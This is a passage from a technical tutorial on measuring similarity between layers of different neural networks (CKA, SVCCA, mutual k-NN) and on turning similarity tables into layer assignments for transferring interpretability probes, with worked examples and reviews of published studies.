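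Suppose each layer has a width of one, and three inputs produce activations $x = (1, 0, -1)$ in one layer and $y = (1, 1, -2)$ in the other. Both already average zero. The numerator is $(x \cdot y)^2 = (1 + 0 + 2)^2 = 9$, and the denominator is $(x \cdot x)(y \cdot y) = 2 \times 6 = 12$. CKA is therefore $9/12 = 0.75$, which for a width of one is the squared correlation.

**SVCCA** first reduces each layer to its main directions of variation. Take the singular value decomposition of $X$ and keep the first $r_X$ left singular vectors, as many as it takes to explain 99% of the variance. These form a matrix $U_X$ with one row per input. Do the same for $Y$. The singular values $\rho_i$ of $U_Y^\top U_X$ are the correlations between the best-matched combinations of directions, and the score is their average:

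$$\text{SVCCA}(X, Y) = \frac{1}{r} \sum_{i=1}^{r} \rho_i, \qquad r = \min(r_X, r_Y)$$

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is the same calculation without the cut. In the example above, both give $\sqrt{0.75} = 0.87$.

The cut matters because CCA can't distinguish between layers once their width reaches the number of inputs. Kornblith and colleagues proved that this is true of any score unaffected by invertible linear maps. With 2,048 texts and two models of width 4,096, CCA would normally give every pair of layers a perfect score.

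**Mutual k-NN** compares only close neighbours. For each input $i$, let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ other inputs whose activations are nearest to it in model A, and $N_k^B(i)$ the same for model B. Then

$$\text{mutual k-NN} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lvert N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i) \rvert}{k}$$

Wolfram and Schein give an example with $k = 10$ and cosine distance. For a text about an ice-climbing training series, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had 7 of their 10 nearest neighbours in common, so that text scores 0.7. The score for the pair of layers is the average over all 2,048 texts.

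The measures differ in which changes leave the score alone:

| Change to one layer's activations | Linear CKA | SVCCA | Mutual k-NN (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate them | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply them all by one positive number | Same | Same | Same |
| Add the same vector to every input | Same | Same | Can change |
| Stretch some directions more than others | Changes | Same, if the same directions survive the cut | Can change |
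| Change the distances but keep their order | Can change | Can change | Same |

Cosine distance depends on where the origin is, so a large vector shared by all inputs can affect which texts count as neighbours. Subtracting the mean across inputs first removes this problem.

### Finding the same layer in a retrained copy

When two models differ in architecture, there is no known correct matching of layers to check a similarity score against. Kornblith and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing networks with identical architectures but different random starting weights. The fifth layer of one network should be more similar to the fifth layer of another than to any other layer.

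They trained ten copies of a 10-layer image network and counted how often the most similar layer was the correct one. They repeated the test, using about 76,000 tokens, on ten transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. They counted the attention and MLP halves of each transformer layer separately, which gives 12 positions. The table shows the percentage of layers each measure matched correctly, with the transformer's activations taken from the residual stream.

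| Measure | Image network | Transformer encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 80.6 | 76.2 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1 | 98.1 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 | 99.3 | 90.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 |
| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7 |
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6 | 95.2 |
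| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 | – |

RBF CKA replaces the dot product between two inputs with $\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, where the bandwidth sets $\sigma$ as a fraction of the median distance. A small bandwidth gives more weight to close neighbours. Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the activations. Linear HSIC is essentially the numerator of the CKA formula. Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time for the image network, with its final output layer excluded, and 8% for the transformer.

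On the image network, CKA did far better than every other kind of measure. On the transformer, linear CKA did worse than plain CCA, and RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.4 scored best. The 99.3% is therefore a poor reason to prefer linear CKA for language models. The weak results for linear regression are also a reason for caution about prediction error, a closely related score that Csordás and colleagues used.

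Retrained copies are the easiest case, because depth, width and training data all match. A measure that fails this test is unlikely to find the right layer in a different model, but passing does not guarantee that it will. The test did not include mutual k-NN. If a developer has released several training runs of the same model, readers can repeat the test with the inputs and measure they plan to use.

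### Deeper networks and runs of similar layers

Kornblith and colleagues also compared image networks of different depths. As they made the networks deeper, the new layers seemed to fall between the old ones, so the layers of a shallow network still had counterparts in the same order. Matching by relative depth assumes this pattern. With the other measures they tried, they found no meaningful correspondence between different architectures.

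Adding depth did not always add new stages. Repeating the layers of a basic 10-layer design 2, 4 and 8 times gave networks of 18, 34 and 66 layers. Average accuracy rose from 93.9% with 10 layers to 94.8% with 18, then fell to 93.7% with 34 and 91.3% with 66. In the 66-layer network, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one, as measured by CKA.

To check that those layers added little, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations at each layer. Accuracy kept improving with depth in the shallower networks but levelled off less than halfway through the deepest one.

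A run of near-identical layers like this contains no single best match. If 35 layers of model B all score between 0.94 and 0.95 against some layer of model A, which one scores highest depends mostly on noise. Transformers are prone to a milder version of this problem because neighbouring states of the residual stream are so alike.

Scoring a model against itself reveals these runs. The diagonal of the resulting table is always 1, and a run appears as a square block of scores close to 1 around it. A match inside such a block is better reported as a range of layers. A second check is to split the texts into several separate groups and find the best layer with each. If the best layers are 22, 23 and 22, the match is reasonably precise, but if they are 18, 31 and 25, it can only be narrowed to a broad band. The groups should not contain repeated texts, since a text's nearest neighbour would then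 be its own copy, which would raise the k-NN score.

### Diagonals in 24 language models

Most earlier studies of this kind compared layers within one model or between copies of one architecture. Wolfram and Schein compared 24 open models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII. The models have 1 to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers, and one of them, Falcon Mamba, has no attention layers. Wolfram and Schein recorded the activations after each layer and scored every pair of layers by mutual k-NN with $k = 10$.

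They found a diagonal in every pair of models, with the best matches between layers at roughly proportional depths. Middle layers matched across models about as well as early and late ones. In the pair where they varied $k$, the scores rose or fell, but the diagonal remained even at $k = 1$.

The diagonal is more informative because the neighbours also changed a great deal within each model. If both models had picked up only one obvious property of each text, every layer would have matched every other. For the ice-climbing text, layers 10 and 30 of Llama 3.1 8B had no nearest neighbours in common. Many of the neighbours at layer 10 ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so that layer may have been responding mainly to how the texts ended. The researchers found no such shared feature at layer 30, yet it shared 6 of its 10 neighbours with layer 40 of Gemma 2 9B.

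#### Testing the diagonal

To test the pattern statistically, Wolfram and Schein had to define a diagonal for a table that is not square. Let $i$ number the layers of the deeper model, which has $n$ layers, and $j$ those of the shallower one, which has $m$. Their generalized diagonal contains every cell with

$$j \le i \le j + (n - m)$$

They then asked whether the average score is higher inside this band than outside it. It was for every pair of models.

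A plain t-test gives p-values of at most $8 \times 10^{-7}$ across all the pairs, but it greatly overstates the evidence because it treats each cell as an independent measurement. All the cells in a row use the same activations from one layer, and neighbouring rows use similar activations.

The researchers instead used a block bootstrap. They cut each table into overlapping 5 × 5 blocks and drew blocks at random to build 100,000 scrambled tables of the same size. The scrambled tables keep the similarity between neighbouring cells but lose the large-scale arrangement. The p-value is the share of scrambled tables in which the band stands out at least as much as in the real one. The largest p-value for any pair was $4.84 \times 10^{-3}$ with 5 × 5 blocks and 0.0154 with 10 × 10 blocks. Every pair therefore passed at the 0.05 level, so the claim that all pairs have the pattern also holds at that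 level.

This is good evidence that early layers match early layers and late layers match late ones, but weaker evidence for relative depth, because the band can be very wide. It covers $m(n - m + 1)$ of the $nm$ cells, which is 26% of the table for models of 42 and 32 layers, 61% for 80 and 32, and 81% for 80 and 16. Matching by layer number follows one edge of the band, last-$n$ matching follows the other, and relative depth runs between them, so the test cannot show which of the three rules is best.

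The 276 pairs formed from the 24 models are also not all independent comparisons. For example, three of the models are 70B Llama models with closely related weights, and eight are instruction-tuned, some of them included alongside their base models.

#### Uneven stretching

The comparison between Llama 3.1 70B (80 layers) and Mistral 7B (32 layers) shows that matching layers can fall far from a straight line. Wolfram and Schein describe the early layers as matching almost one-to-one. Many of Llama's middle layers correspond to only a few in Mistral. The late layers all resemble one another, and the diagonal fades.

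They report that this pattern is typical when models differ greatly in size, and that the first 15 to 20 layers generally match one-to-one. They suggest that models of any size need a similar number of layers to parse their input, while a smaller model can compress the more abstract work in its middle layers.

Relative depth places a finding at layer 10 of Mistral 7B at layer 25 of the Llama model, but a one-to-one match places it at about layer 10. A search that extends 15% of the depth on either side of layer 25 would cover layers 13 to 37 and miss the one-to-one match. This supports the rule that keeps the first few layers one-to-one and stretches only the middle. It also fits two of the three pairs measured by Chen and colleagues, in which the partner in the deeper model came earlier than relative depth predicted.

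### How the inputs change the table

The diagonal in these tables depends on both the models and the texts. Movie reviews gave much the same pattern as other web text, but Wolfram and Schein found clear changes with three other kinds of input.

In one test, one model received English book passages and the other received German translations of them. The scores fell and the diagonal became weak. The middle layers of the two models still resembled each other more than they resembled early or late layers. This result is consistent with the middle layers representing meaning more than wording, but the test does not establish that they do.

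A second test compared Gemma 2 9B with its instruction-tuned version, which has had extra training to follow requests. On web text, the comparison showed a strong diagonal at every depth. On prompts written to test instruction following, the late layers were much less similar. Web text alone would have suggested that any late-layer finding about one model would apply unchanged to the other, which could be wrong for findings about refusals or obedience.

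The third test used 2,048 random strings of 100 characters. The models still had many neighbours in common, but the table had no diagonal. Early and late layers all resembled one another, while middle layers did not match across models. The early and late layers grouped strings by their final characters, so the neighbours of a string ending in "Uc" also ended in "Uc". A high score can therefore come from something as shallow as a shared ending, and using only the last token probably makes this more likely. Averaging over tokens, or cutting each text at a random point, would show whether the endings matter.

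### How high a score is by chance

Two unrelated sets of activations rarely score zero. Wolfram and Schein calculate that random neighbours would give a mutual k-NN score of $k/(n-1)$, which is $10/2047$, or about 0.005, in their setup. They estimate the probability of reaching 0.4 by chance at around $10^{-143{,}449}$.

The chance level of CKA can be much higher. For two sets of pure noise with width $d$, spread equally in all directions, linear CKA is about

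$$\frac{d}{n + d}$$

With 2,048 inputs and a width of 4,096, the chance level is 0.67. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still differs between models and between layers. A layer can therefore have the highest score in a row of the table partly because its activations vary along more directions.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for this by shuffling. They keep model A's activations in order and shuffle the order of model B's inputs, so that each text in A gets paired with an unrelated text in B. They score the shuffled data and repeat this, 200 times in their tests on artificial data. They then put the real score and the shuffled scores in order and take the value 95% of the way up as a threshold $\tau$. The calibrated score is

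$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

With a threshold of 0.40, a raw CKA of 0.60 becomes $(0.60 - 0.40) / (1 - 0.40) \approx 0.33$. A perfect score stays at 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0.

The method assumes that any order of the inputs would be equally likely if the models were unrelated. Tokens from the same text break this assumption because they resemble each other. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped data needs a restricted shuffle that keeps the groups intact.

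Searching for the best pair raises the chance level again, because the highest of 2,560 scores is above average even when nothing matches, and deeper models have more pairs to search. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all of model B's layers, take the highest score in each shuffled table, and set the threshold from those highest scores. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For mutual k-NN, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

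They conclude that larger models increasingly place the same inputs near each other, but find little evidence that the models share an overall arrangement of inputs. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the second conclusion, arguing that calibrating the highest score can itself remove a real trend, because the score's chance level rises with the number of directions over which the activations spread. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration turned a positive trend of 0.68 between CKA and model size into a negative one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its original sign.

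The dispute over whether models become more alike with size also affects layer matching. To choose a partner for one layer, it makes sense to compare cells after removing each cell's own chance level. The threshold for the highest score is instead used to test whether the two models match anywhere. Gröger and colleagues showed with artificial data that calibrating each cell separately and then reporting only the highest score still overstates the match.

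Mutual k-NN scores also depend on the number of inputs. Adding texts while keeping $k = 10$ brings the ten nearest neighbours closer to each text, so the score measures agreement on finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues show that this at least partly explains why mutual k-NN scores fall sharply on larger sets. In their tests, the scores stayed roughly stable when $k$ grew in proportion to the number of inputs. A comparison between sets of 2,048 and 20,480 texts should therefore use $k = 10$ for the smaller set and $k = 100$ for the larger.

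### When a few directions decide the score

Linear CKA gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. Kornblith and colleagues show this by rewriting it as

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \lambda_i\, \mu_j\, (u_i \cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the pattern that model A's $i$-th main direction shows across inputs, and $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance along that direction. $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ are the corresponding quantities for model B. Each match between a direction in A and a direction in B counts in proportion to the product of their variances, so high-variance directions count far more than their share.

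Suppose each layer has one direction with variance 100, which is only half of its total variance, and 100 directions with variance 1. If the two layers match perfectly on the large direction and share nothing else, CKA is $100^2 / (100^2 + 100 \times 1^2) = 0.99$. The average squared correlation from CCA, which counts every direction equally, is $1/101$, or about 0.01, and neither number alone describes the two layers well.

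In trained networks, the shared part can be very small. Kornblith and colleagues found that in the second-last layer of their image networks, two copies had only about ten directions in common, the same as the number of classes the network distinguished. In language models, the few coordinates with extreme values add to the risk, because CKA will be high across the whole table if many layers share them.

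A simple check is to remove the few largest directions from both layers and score the layers again. If the best match stays within a layer or two of where it was, it didn't depend on those directions. If it moves much further, or the diagonal disappears, the original scores mostly reflected those directions rather than the rest of the activations.

### When the measures disagree

Two measures can give different layer matches even when neither is faulty. Gröger and colleagues point to several earlier evaluations in which the choice of measure changed the overall conclusion. Wolfram and Schein note that some earlier comparisons of language models used measures that did not reveal a diagonal.

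It helps to run two measures that are sensitive to different things, such as mutual k-NN and either CKA or SVCCA. Suppose CKA matches layer 12 of model A to layer 19 of model B. If mutual k-NN matches it to layer 21, the two results are close enough to search around layer 20. If mutual k-NN matches it to layer 30 instead, layer 12 probably shares its broad arrangement with layer 19 and its fine detail with layer 30. The more relevant match then depends on the finding. A probe that separates two large groups of inputs needs the broad arrangement to carry over, while a feature that responds to one rare topic may depend more on close neighbours. With labels, a direct test at both layers would show which match to use.

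### A pair with no clear diagonal

All 24 models in Wolfram and Schein's study learned to predict text. Networks trained for different tasks may not share a sequence of stages. *ROCKET* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenVLA-7B, which controls robots from camera images and written instructions, with VGGT, a vision model that reconstructs the three-dimensional shape of a scene. The two models divide images into different grids, so the researchers resampled VGGT's activations to fit OpenVLA's grid before computing linear CKA for pairs of layers.

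Similarity was highest at VGGT's early layers and generally fell with depth. This suggests that even OpenVLA's late layers match VGGT's early ones best. If so, the highest values in the table lie along one side instead of the diagonal, and matching layers by relative depth would pair late layers that have little in common by this measure.

VGGT's late layers were useful for training OpenVLA despite their low similarity. An earlier method trained layer 24 of OpenVLA's 32 to resemble VGGT's last layer, and the resulting robot policy succeeded on 98.5% of tasks in a standard benchmark. Sun and colleagues reached the same figure by training ten pairs of layers at once. But this training changes OpenVLA's activations to create a match, so its success is not evidence that the layers corresponded beforehand.

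When a table has no diagonal, one should first rule out simpler causes by trying other inputs, a second measure and the shuffled baseline. For example, language models that have a diagonal on ordinary text lost it on random strings. If the diagonal still does not appear, there is no good reason to use relative depth for that pair of models. Without labels for a direct test with probes, the highest-scoring layer is only a candidate, and algorithms that choose pairs of layers from the table will return an answer even when no real correspondence exists.

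## Turning a similarity table into a layer assignment

A similarity matrix scores every pair of layers, but a probe has to go to a particular layer. A layer assignment is the rule or list that says which layer or layers of model B stand for each layer of model A, and different rules can produce different assignments from the same scores. Take a made-up table for a model A with 3 layers and a model B with 5:

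| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Four rules give four different answers:

| Rule | A1 | A2 | A3 | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score in each row | B1 | B5 | B4 | 2.45 | 0.82 |
| Best one-to-one choice that keeps the order | B1 | B3 | B4 | 2.40 | 0.80 |
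| Relative depth | B2 | B3 | B5 | 2.20 | 0.73 |
| Optimal transport with equal weights | B1, B2 | B2, B3, B5 | B4, B5 | 2.31 | 0.77 |

The first rule always has the highest total because it takes the best cell in every row, so its high total is no reason to prefer it.

### The highest score in each row

Row-wise matching pairs A2 with B5 and A3 with B4, which reverses their order. Matching from B to A doesn't reveal the problem here, because A1, A2 and A3 are also the best matches for B1, B5 and B4, respectively. The reversal depends on a difference of 0.05 between B5 and B3 in the second row.

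Row-wise matching can also assign several layers of A to the same layer of B and leave other layers of B unused. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, add that a very wide layer may look similar to every layer it is compared with, and so be chosen for many rows.

### Keeping the layers in order

A monotone assignment gives later layers of A later partners in B. Networks with 3 and 5 layers have only ten such one-to-one assignments, but networks with 32 and 80 layers have about $2 \times 10^{22}$. Dynamic programming finds the best one without listing them all, by solving the problem for the first few layers and extending the solution to later ones.

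Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On Cross-Layer Alignment for Model Fusion of Heterogeneous Neural Networks*, used this method to merge image networks of different depths into one. They minimised a cost of one minus CKA, which is equivalent to maximising similarity. Let $S_{ij}$ be the score for layer $i$ of A and layer $j$ of B, and let $T(i,j)$ be the best total when the first $i$ layers of A have partners among the first $j$ layers of B. Then

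$$T(i,j) = \max\{\,T(i,j-1),\;\; T(i-1,j-1) + S_{ij}\,\}$$

with $T(0,j) = 0$, and cells with $j < i$ ruled out. The first option leaves layer $j$ of B without a partner, and the second pairs it with layer $i$ of A. For the example, the totals are:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A2 | – | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.65 |
| A3 | – | – | 2.00 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

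Working backward from the bottom right recovers the assignment. The total there equals the one to its left, so B5 has no partner. The 2.40 under B4 is $1.60 + 0.80$, so A3 pairs with B4. The 1.60 under B3 is $0.90 + 0.70$, so A2 pairs with B3. A1 pairs with B1.

Nguyen and colleagues also fixed the first and last hidden layers as pairs, because those layers usually matter most for performance. In the example, this forces A3 to be matched with B5 and lowers the best total to 2.30, with A2 still matched with B3. Fixing the ends makes sense when both models have the same kind of input and output, unless the table shows that one model has extra layers at the end with no counterpart.

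Nguyen and colleagues transferred weights from an 18-layer image network to a 34-layer one, and compared their assignment with an earlier rule called the longest chain. Before any further training, accuracy on a ten-class benchmark was 61.3% with their assignment and 18.3% with the longest chain. Fine-tuning almost eliminated the difference, raising accuracy to 93.9% and 93.7% respectively.

### A penalty for leaving proportional depth

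A monotone assignment can still drift far from relative depth, for example by packing all of A's layers into the first half of B. Bhattacharya, Kalsariya and Manwani (2026), in *Training-Free Cross-Architecture Merging for Graph Neural Networks*, discourage this with a penalty. They merge networks that process graphs, meaning sets of nodes joined by links. Their method finds a path through the CKA table:

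$$D(i,j) = S_{ij} + \max\begin{cases} D(i-1,\,j-1) \\ D(i-1,\,j) - \gamma\,\delta(i,j) \\ D(i,\,j-1) - \gamma\,\delta(i,j) \end{cases} \qquad \delta(i,j) = \left|\frac{i}{L} - \frac{j}{M}\right|$$

Here $L$ and $M$ are the numbers of layers in A and B. The path runs from the two inputs to the two final layers. A diagonal step advances both models and has no penalty. A horizontal or vertical step advances only one model, and its penalty grows with the distance from proportional depth, with $\gamma$ setting the penalty's strength. Only cells reached by a diagonal step become matches, so each layer has at most one match.

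The recurrence adds the similarity of every cell on the path, so paths through more cells tend to get higher totals. In the example, the table has no row for the inputs, so let the path start at A1–B1 and end at A3–B5. For any $\gamma$ below 1.8, the best path has no diagonal steps, and A2 and A3 get no partners. Above 1.8, it gives A2–B3 and A3–B4, the same answer as before. Adding $S_{ij}$ only on diagonal steps fixes this, and the example then matches A1, A2 and A3 to B1, B3 and B4 for every positive $\gamma$.

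The published results provide little evidence of how well the penalty works. The graph networks had two or three layers, so with both ends fixed there was at most one layer left to place. Bhattacharya and colleagues measured the fraction of each original network's accuracy that the merged network kept, and reported the lower fraction. For one pair of architectures on a citation dataset, it was 0.62 to 0.90 at equal depth but only 0.32 to 0.44 at unequal depth. For another pair, it stayed between 0.63 and 0.94. They attribute the worst losses mainly to one type of layer that linear maps translate poorly.

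### Matching one layer to a group

One-to-one matching leaves two of B's five layers unmatched. If B uses several layers for a computation that A performs in one, it is better to divide B's layers into consecutive groups, one for each layer of A.

Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Heterogeneous Model Merging*, do this in two ways. One scores every layer in a group against its partner in A. Written as a recurrence, with the same $T$ as before except that every layer of B now joins a group, this is

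$$T(i,j) = S_{ij} + \max\{\,T(i,j-1),\;\; T(i-1,j-1)\,\}$$

Layer $j$ of B either joins layer $j-1$'s group or starts a new one. In the example, the groups are B1–B2, B3 and B4–B5, with an average similarity of 0.78 over B's five layers. The other version scores only the last layer of each group, so the groups are B1, B2–B3 and B4–B5.

When Xu and colleagues merged image networks, scoring every layer raised accuracy over the combined classes in all eight comparisons, by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. Either version can produce very long groups. *Breaking the Architecture Barrier* (2022), which describes a method for transferring weights between networks, limits group length with a factor that lowers the score per layer as a group grows.

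For a finding from a probe, a group is best treated as a short list of layers to test, because a probe reads one state of the residual stream, which already contains everything the layers below have added. The group matters more when the finding is about what a layer computes. If one layer of A moves information between two tokens, several layers of B may each do part of this, and disabling any one of them might have little effect.

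Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, provide some indirect evidence for this. They study computation that layers produce only together. For two layers of one model, with updates $g_i$ and $g_j$, they measure how much the earlier update changes the later one:

$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h)$$

They extend this to groups of up to six adjacent layers by subtracting whatever smaller groups already explain. In seven language models, the joint part grew during training for every group size, and deleting it did more damage than deleting a random vector of the same length. For groups of three in Pythia-6.9B, deleting the joint part raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) 809-fold, while deleting the random vector raised it 2-fold.

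All these comparisons are within a single model, so they don't establish that matching groups across models works better than matching single layers. They do suggest caution in choosing groups by similarity. Kim and Lim found that pairs of layers with high CKA tended to have weaker joint computation, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.66, so the layers in a run of similar layers don't necessarily work together.

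### Optimal transport across layers

Optimal transport replaces the choice of a partner with a plan for dividing up weight. Each layer of A has weight $1/L$ to give away, each layer of B must receive $1/M$, and $P_{ij}$ is the amount that goes from layer $i$ to layer $j$:

$$\max_{P \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} S_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}, \qquad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{M}$$

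The best plan for the example is below, with each entry as a share of that A layer's weight:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 60% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 20% | 60% | 0 | 20% |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 40% |

Each column adds up to 60% because B's five layers share the total weight of A's three, so at most 60% of A1's weight can go to B1. The three rows score 0.86, 0.69 and 0.76, which average 0.77.

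The plan can break the layer order, as it does here by sending some of A2's weight to B5 and some of A3's to B4. With equal weights, only one plan preserves the order, whatever the scores are. It fills B from left to right and gives A2 20% on B2, 60% on B3 and 20% on B4, for an average of 0.753. This is a blended form of relative depth matching. Order-preserving optimal transport with equal weights therefore can't detect uneven stretching, such as the one-to-one early layers that Wolfram and Schein saw between Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, because every Mistral layer would have to cover two and a half Llama layers.

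Shah and Khosla use two levels of transport. The inner level compares two layers by matching their units by correlation across inputs, and the transport cost of the best match becomes one cell of the table. The outer level solves the problem above, but minimises cost instead of maximising similarity. To test a transport plan, they rebuild each layer of A from the weighted layers of B and measure the correlation with A's real activations on held-out inputs.

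The table gives these correlations for six pairs of language models. "Shuffled" means that the rows of the plan were randomly reassigned, and "top layer only" means that just the layer with the most weight was kept.

| Pair | Transport | Shuffled | Top layer only | Row-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.502 | 0.505 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.467 | 0.477 |
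| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.511 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.498 | 0.524 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.345 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.338 | 0.346 |

Transport beats row-wise matching in all six pairs, but most of the gain seems to come from blending layers rather than choosing the right ones. Even the shuffled plan beats row-wise matching in four pairs, and transport loses to row-wise matching every time when it is limited to one layer. This test therefore doesn't support using transport to choose a single layer for a probe.

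Shah and Khosla also report that the transport plans lie much closer to the diagonal than row-wise matches do. On their scale, a perfect diagonal scores 1 and an even spread over the table scores about 0.65. Transport scores 0.83 to 0.96, and row-wise matching scores 0.59 to 0.93. Part of this difference comes from the equal weights, which stop many rows from choosing the same layer.

Their brain data make a better test because the right answer is known. They compared scans of four people's visual cortex on the same 1,000 images, treating seven brain regions as layers. Transport matched every region to the same region in the other person, in all six pairs of people. Row-wise matching made some mistakes, although its correlations were higher by at most 0.003, with a spread of 0.003 to 0.008 across five random splits. Requiring every region to have a partner therefore corrected errors with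 almost no loss of correlation. However, the plan is one-to-one when the numbers of regions are equal, so this result is weak evidence about models of different depth.

For image transformers, transport did better than the row-wise version in five of ten pairs, and in all ten when the method could also rotate the activations before matching units. But the row-wise version with rotation was probably a weak baseline, because it scored exactly 0.50 for closeness to the diagonal in every pair, which is the score when every row is matched to the same end layer.

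Rotation took too much computation for the language models, although their coordinates are largely arbitrary. Skipping the unit matching and applying only the outer level to a table of CKA or mutual k-NN scores takes less computation. The outer level is a small linear programme even for models with 80 layers.

### Layer maps from knowledge distillation

Many of these rules predate their use in interpretability. In knowledge distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a large teacher, often by copying its activations as well as its outputs. If the student has fewer layers than the teacher, someone has to choose which teacher layers it copies.

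*Distiller* (2021) compares three ways to match student layers to teacher layers. "Skip", or relative-depth matching, takes evenly spaced teacher layers, so a 3-layer student of a 12-layer teacher copies layers 4, 8 and 12. "Last", or last-$n$ matching, takes layers 10, 11 and 12. The third, from *BERT-EMD* (2020), lets every student layer learn from any mixture of teacher layers, with weights set by optimal transport. *Marginal Utility Diminishes* (2021) also tries matching the student's top layer to teacher layer 8 or 10 instead of 12. In *Neural Architecture Search for Effective Teacher-Student Knowledge Transfer in Language Models* (2023), each student layer copies both its "skip" and "last" teacher layers, which worked better than any map tested that gave each student layer only one teacher layer.

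In *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, Yu, Wen and Mou (2025) tested how much the map matters by including maps that should fail. They trained 3-layer students to match layers of 12-layer teachers in forward, reverse or random order, or to match the teacher's middle layer at every student layer. The table shows accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and BLEU, a score for translation quality.

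| Layer map | MNLI, random starting weights | MNLI, weights copied from teacher | Translation, weights copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer matching | 63.2 | 77.4 | 22.36 |
| Forward | 72.5 | 79.7 | 22.65 |
| Reverse | 69.3 | 79.2 | 21.57 |
| All to the middle layer | 74.0 | 79.4 | 21.89 |
| Random order | 71.2 | 79.3 | 22.04 |

On MNLI, copying layers in reverse order worked much better than copying none, and nearly as well as copying them in the right order. Yu and colleagues explain this by measuring the angles between the directions from a student layer to the teacher's layers. These directions are mostly similar, so pulling the student towards any teacher layer moves it roughly the same way.

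Distillation changes the student to fit the layer map, as happened to OpenVLA when other researchers later trained it to resemble VGGT, so a student that performs well isn't evidence that the map was right. When a probe is moved between two frozen models, neither model changes to fit the map. The rules used in distillation are still useful as candidates, but their success there doesn't show that they will work for probes.

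### When to enforce order

Enforcing order makes sense when the table has a visible diagonal. The scores of the other layers then help to place the layer of interest. In the example, A2's row slightly favours B5, but A3 matches B4 strongly enough that enforcing order assigns A2 to B3.

Assuming that layers match in order is a poor choice when the table shows no diagonal pattern, as with OpenVLA and VGGT. Comparing the order-preserving total with the row-wise total helps test the assumption. In the example, preserving order lowers the total by 0.05 out of 2.45, which is small enough to ignore. If the drop is large and stays large with other inputs, the two models may do some things in a different order, and an order-preserving assignment would hide this.

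### Flat rows and unstable choices

The second row of the example is nearly flat, with four of its five scores between 0.60 and 0.75. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.04, the difference between the B3 and B5 scores has a standard deviation of 0.057, and B3 would score higher than B5 in about 19% of new input samples. The order-preserving assignment is more stable because moving A2 away from B3 lowers the total by at least 0.10. The closest alternative would have a higher total in only about 4% of new samples.

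Real errors are not independent, since every cell uses the same inputs, so it is better to measure the instability directly:

1. Draw half of the inputs at random, without repeats, and keep tokens from the same text together.
2. Rebuild the similarity table. For mutual k-NN, halve $k$ as well.
3. Run the assignment rule again.
4. Repeat this 100 times, and count how often each layer of A goes to each layer of B.

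Half-samples vary about as much as new full-size samples would, at least for simple averages. Nguyen and colleagues point out that several assignments can tie for the best total, in which case their program returns the first one it reaches. An exact tie will not show up in the counts if the program always breaks it the same way, so the runners-up are worth listing too.

The result should include how often each layer was matched across the draws. If A2 matches B3 in 80 draws and B2 in 20, that supports searching those two neighbouring layers. If the draws split between B2 and B5, reporting a range from B2 to B5 would be misleading, because the layers in between may match worse than either end. It is then better to test the probe at B2 and B5.

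## Fitting a linear map between two layers

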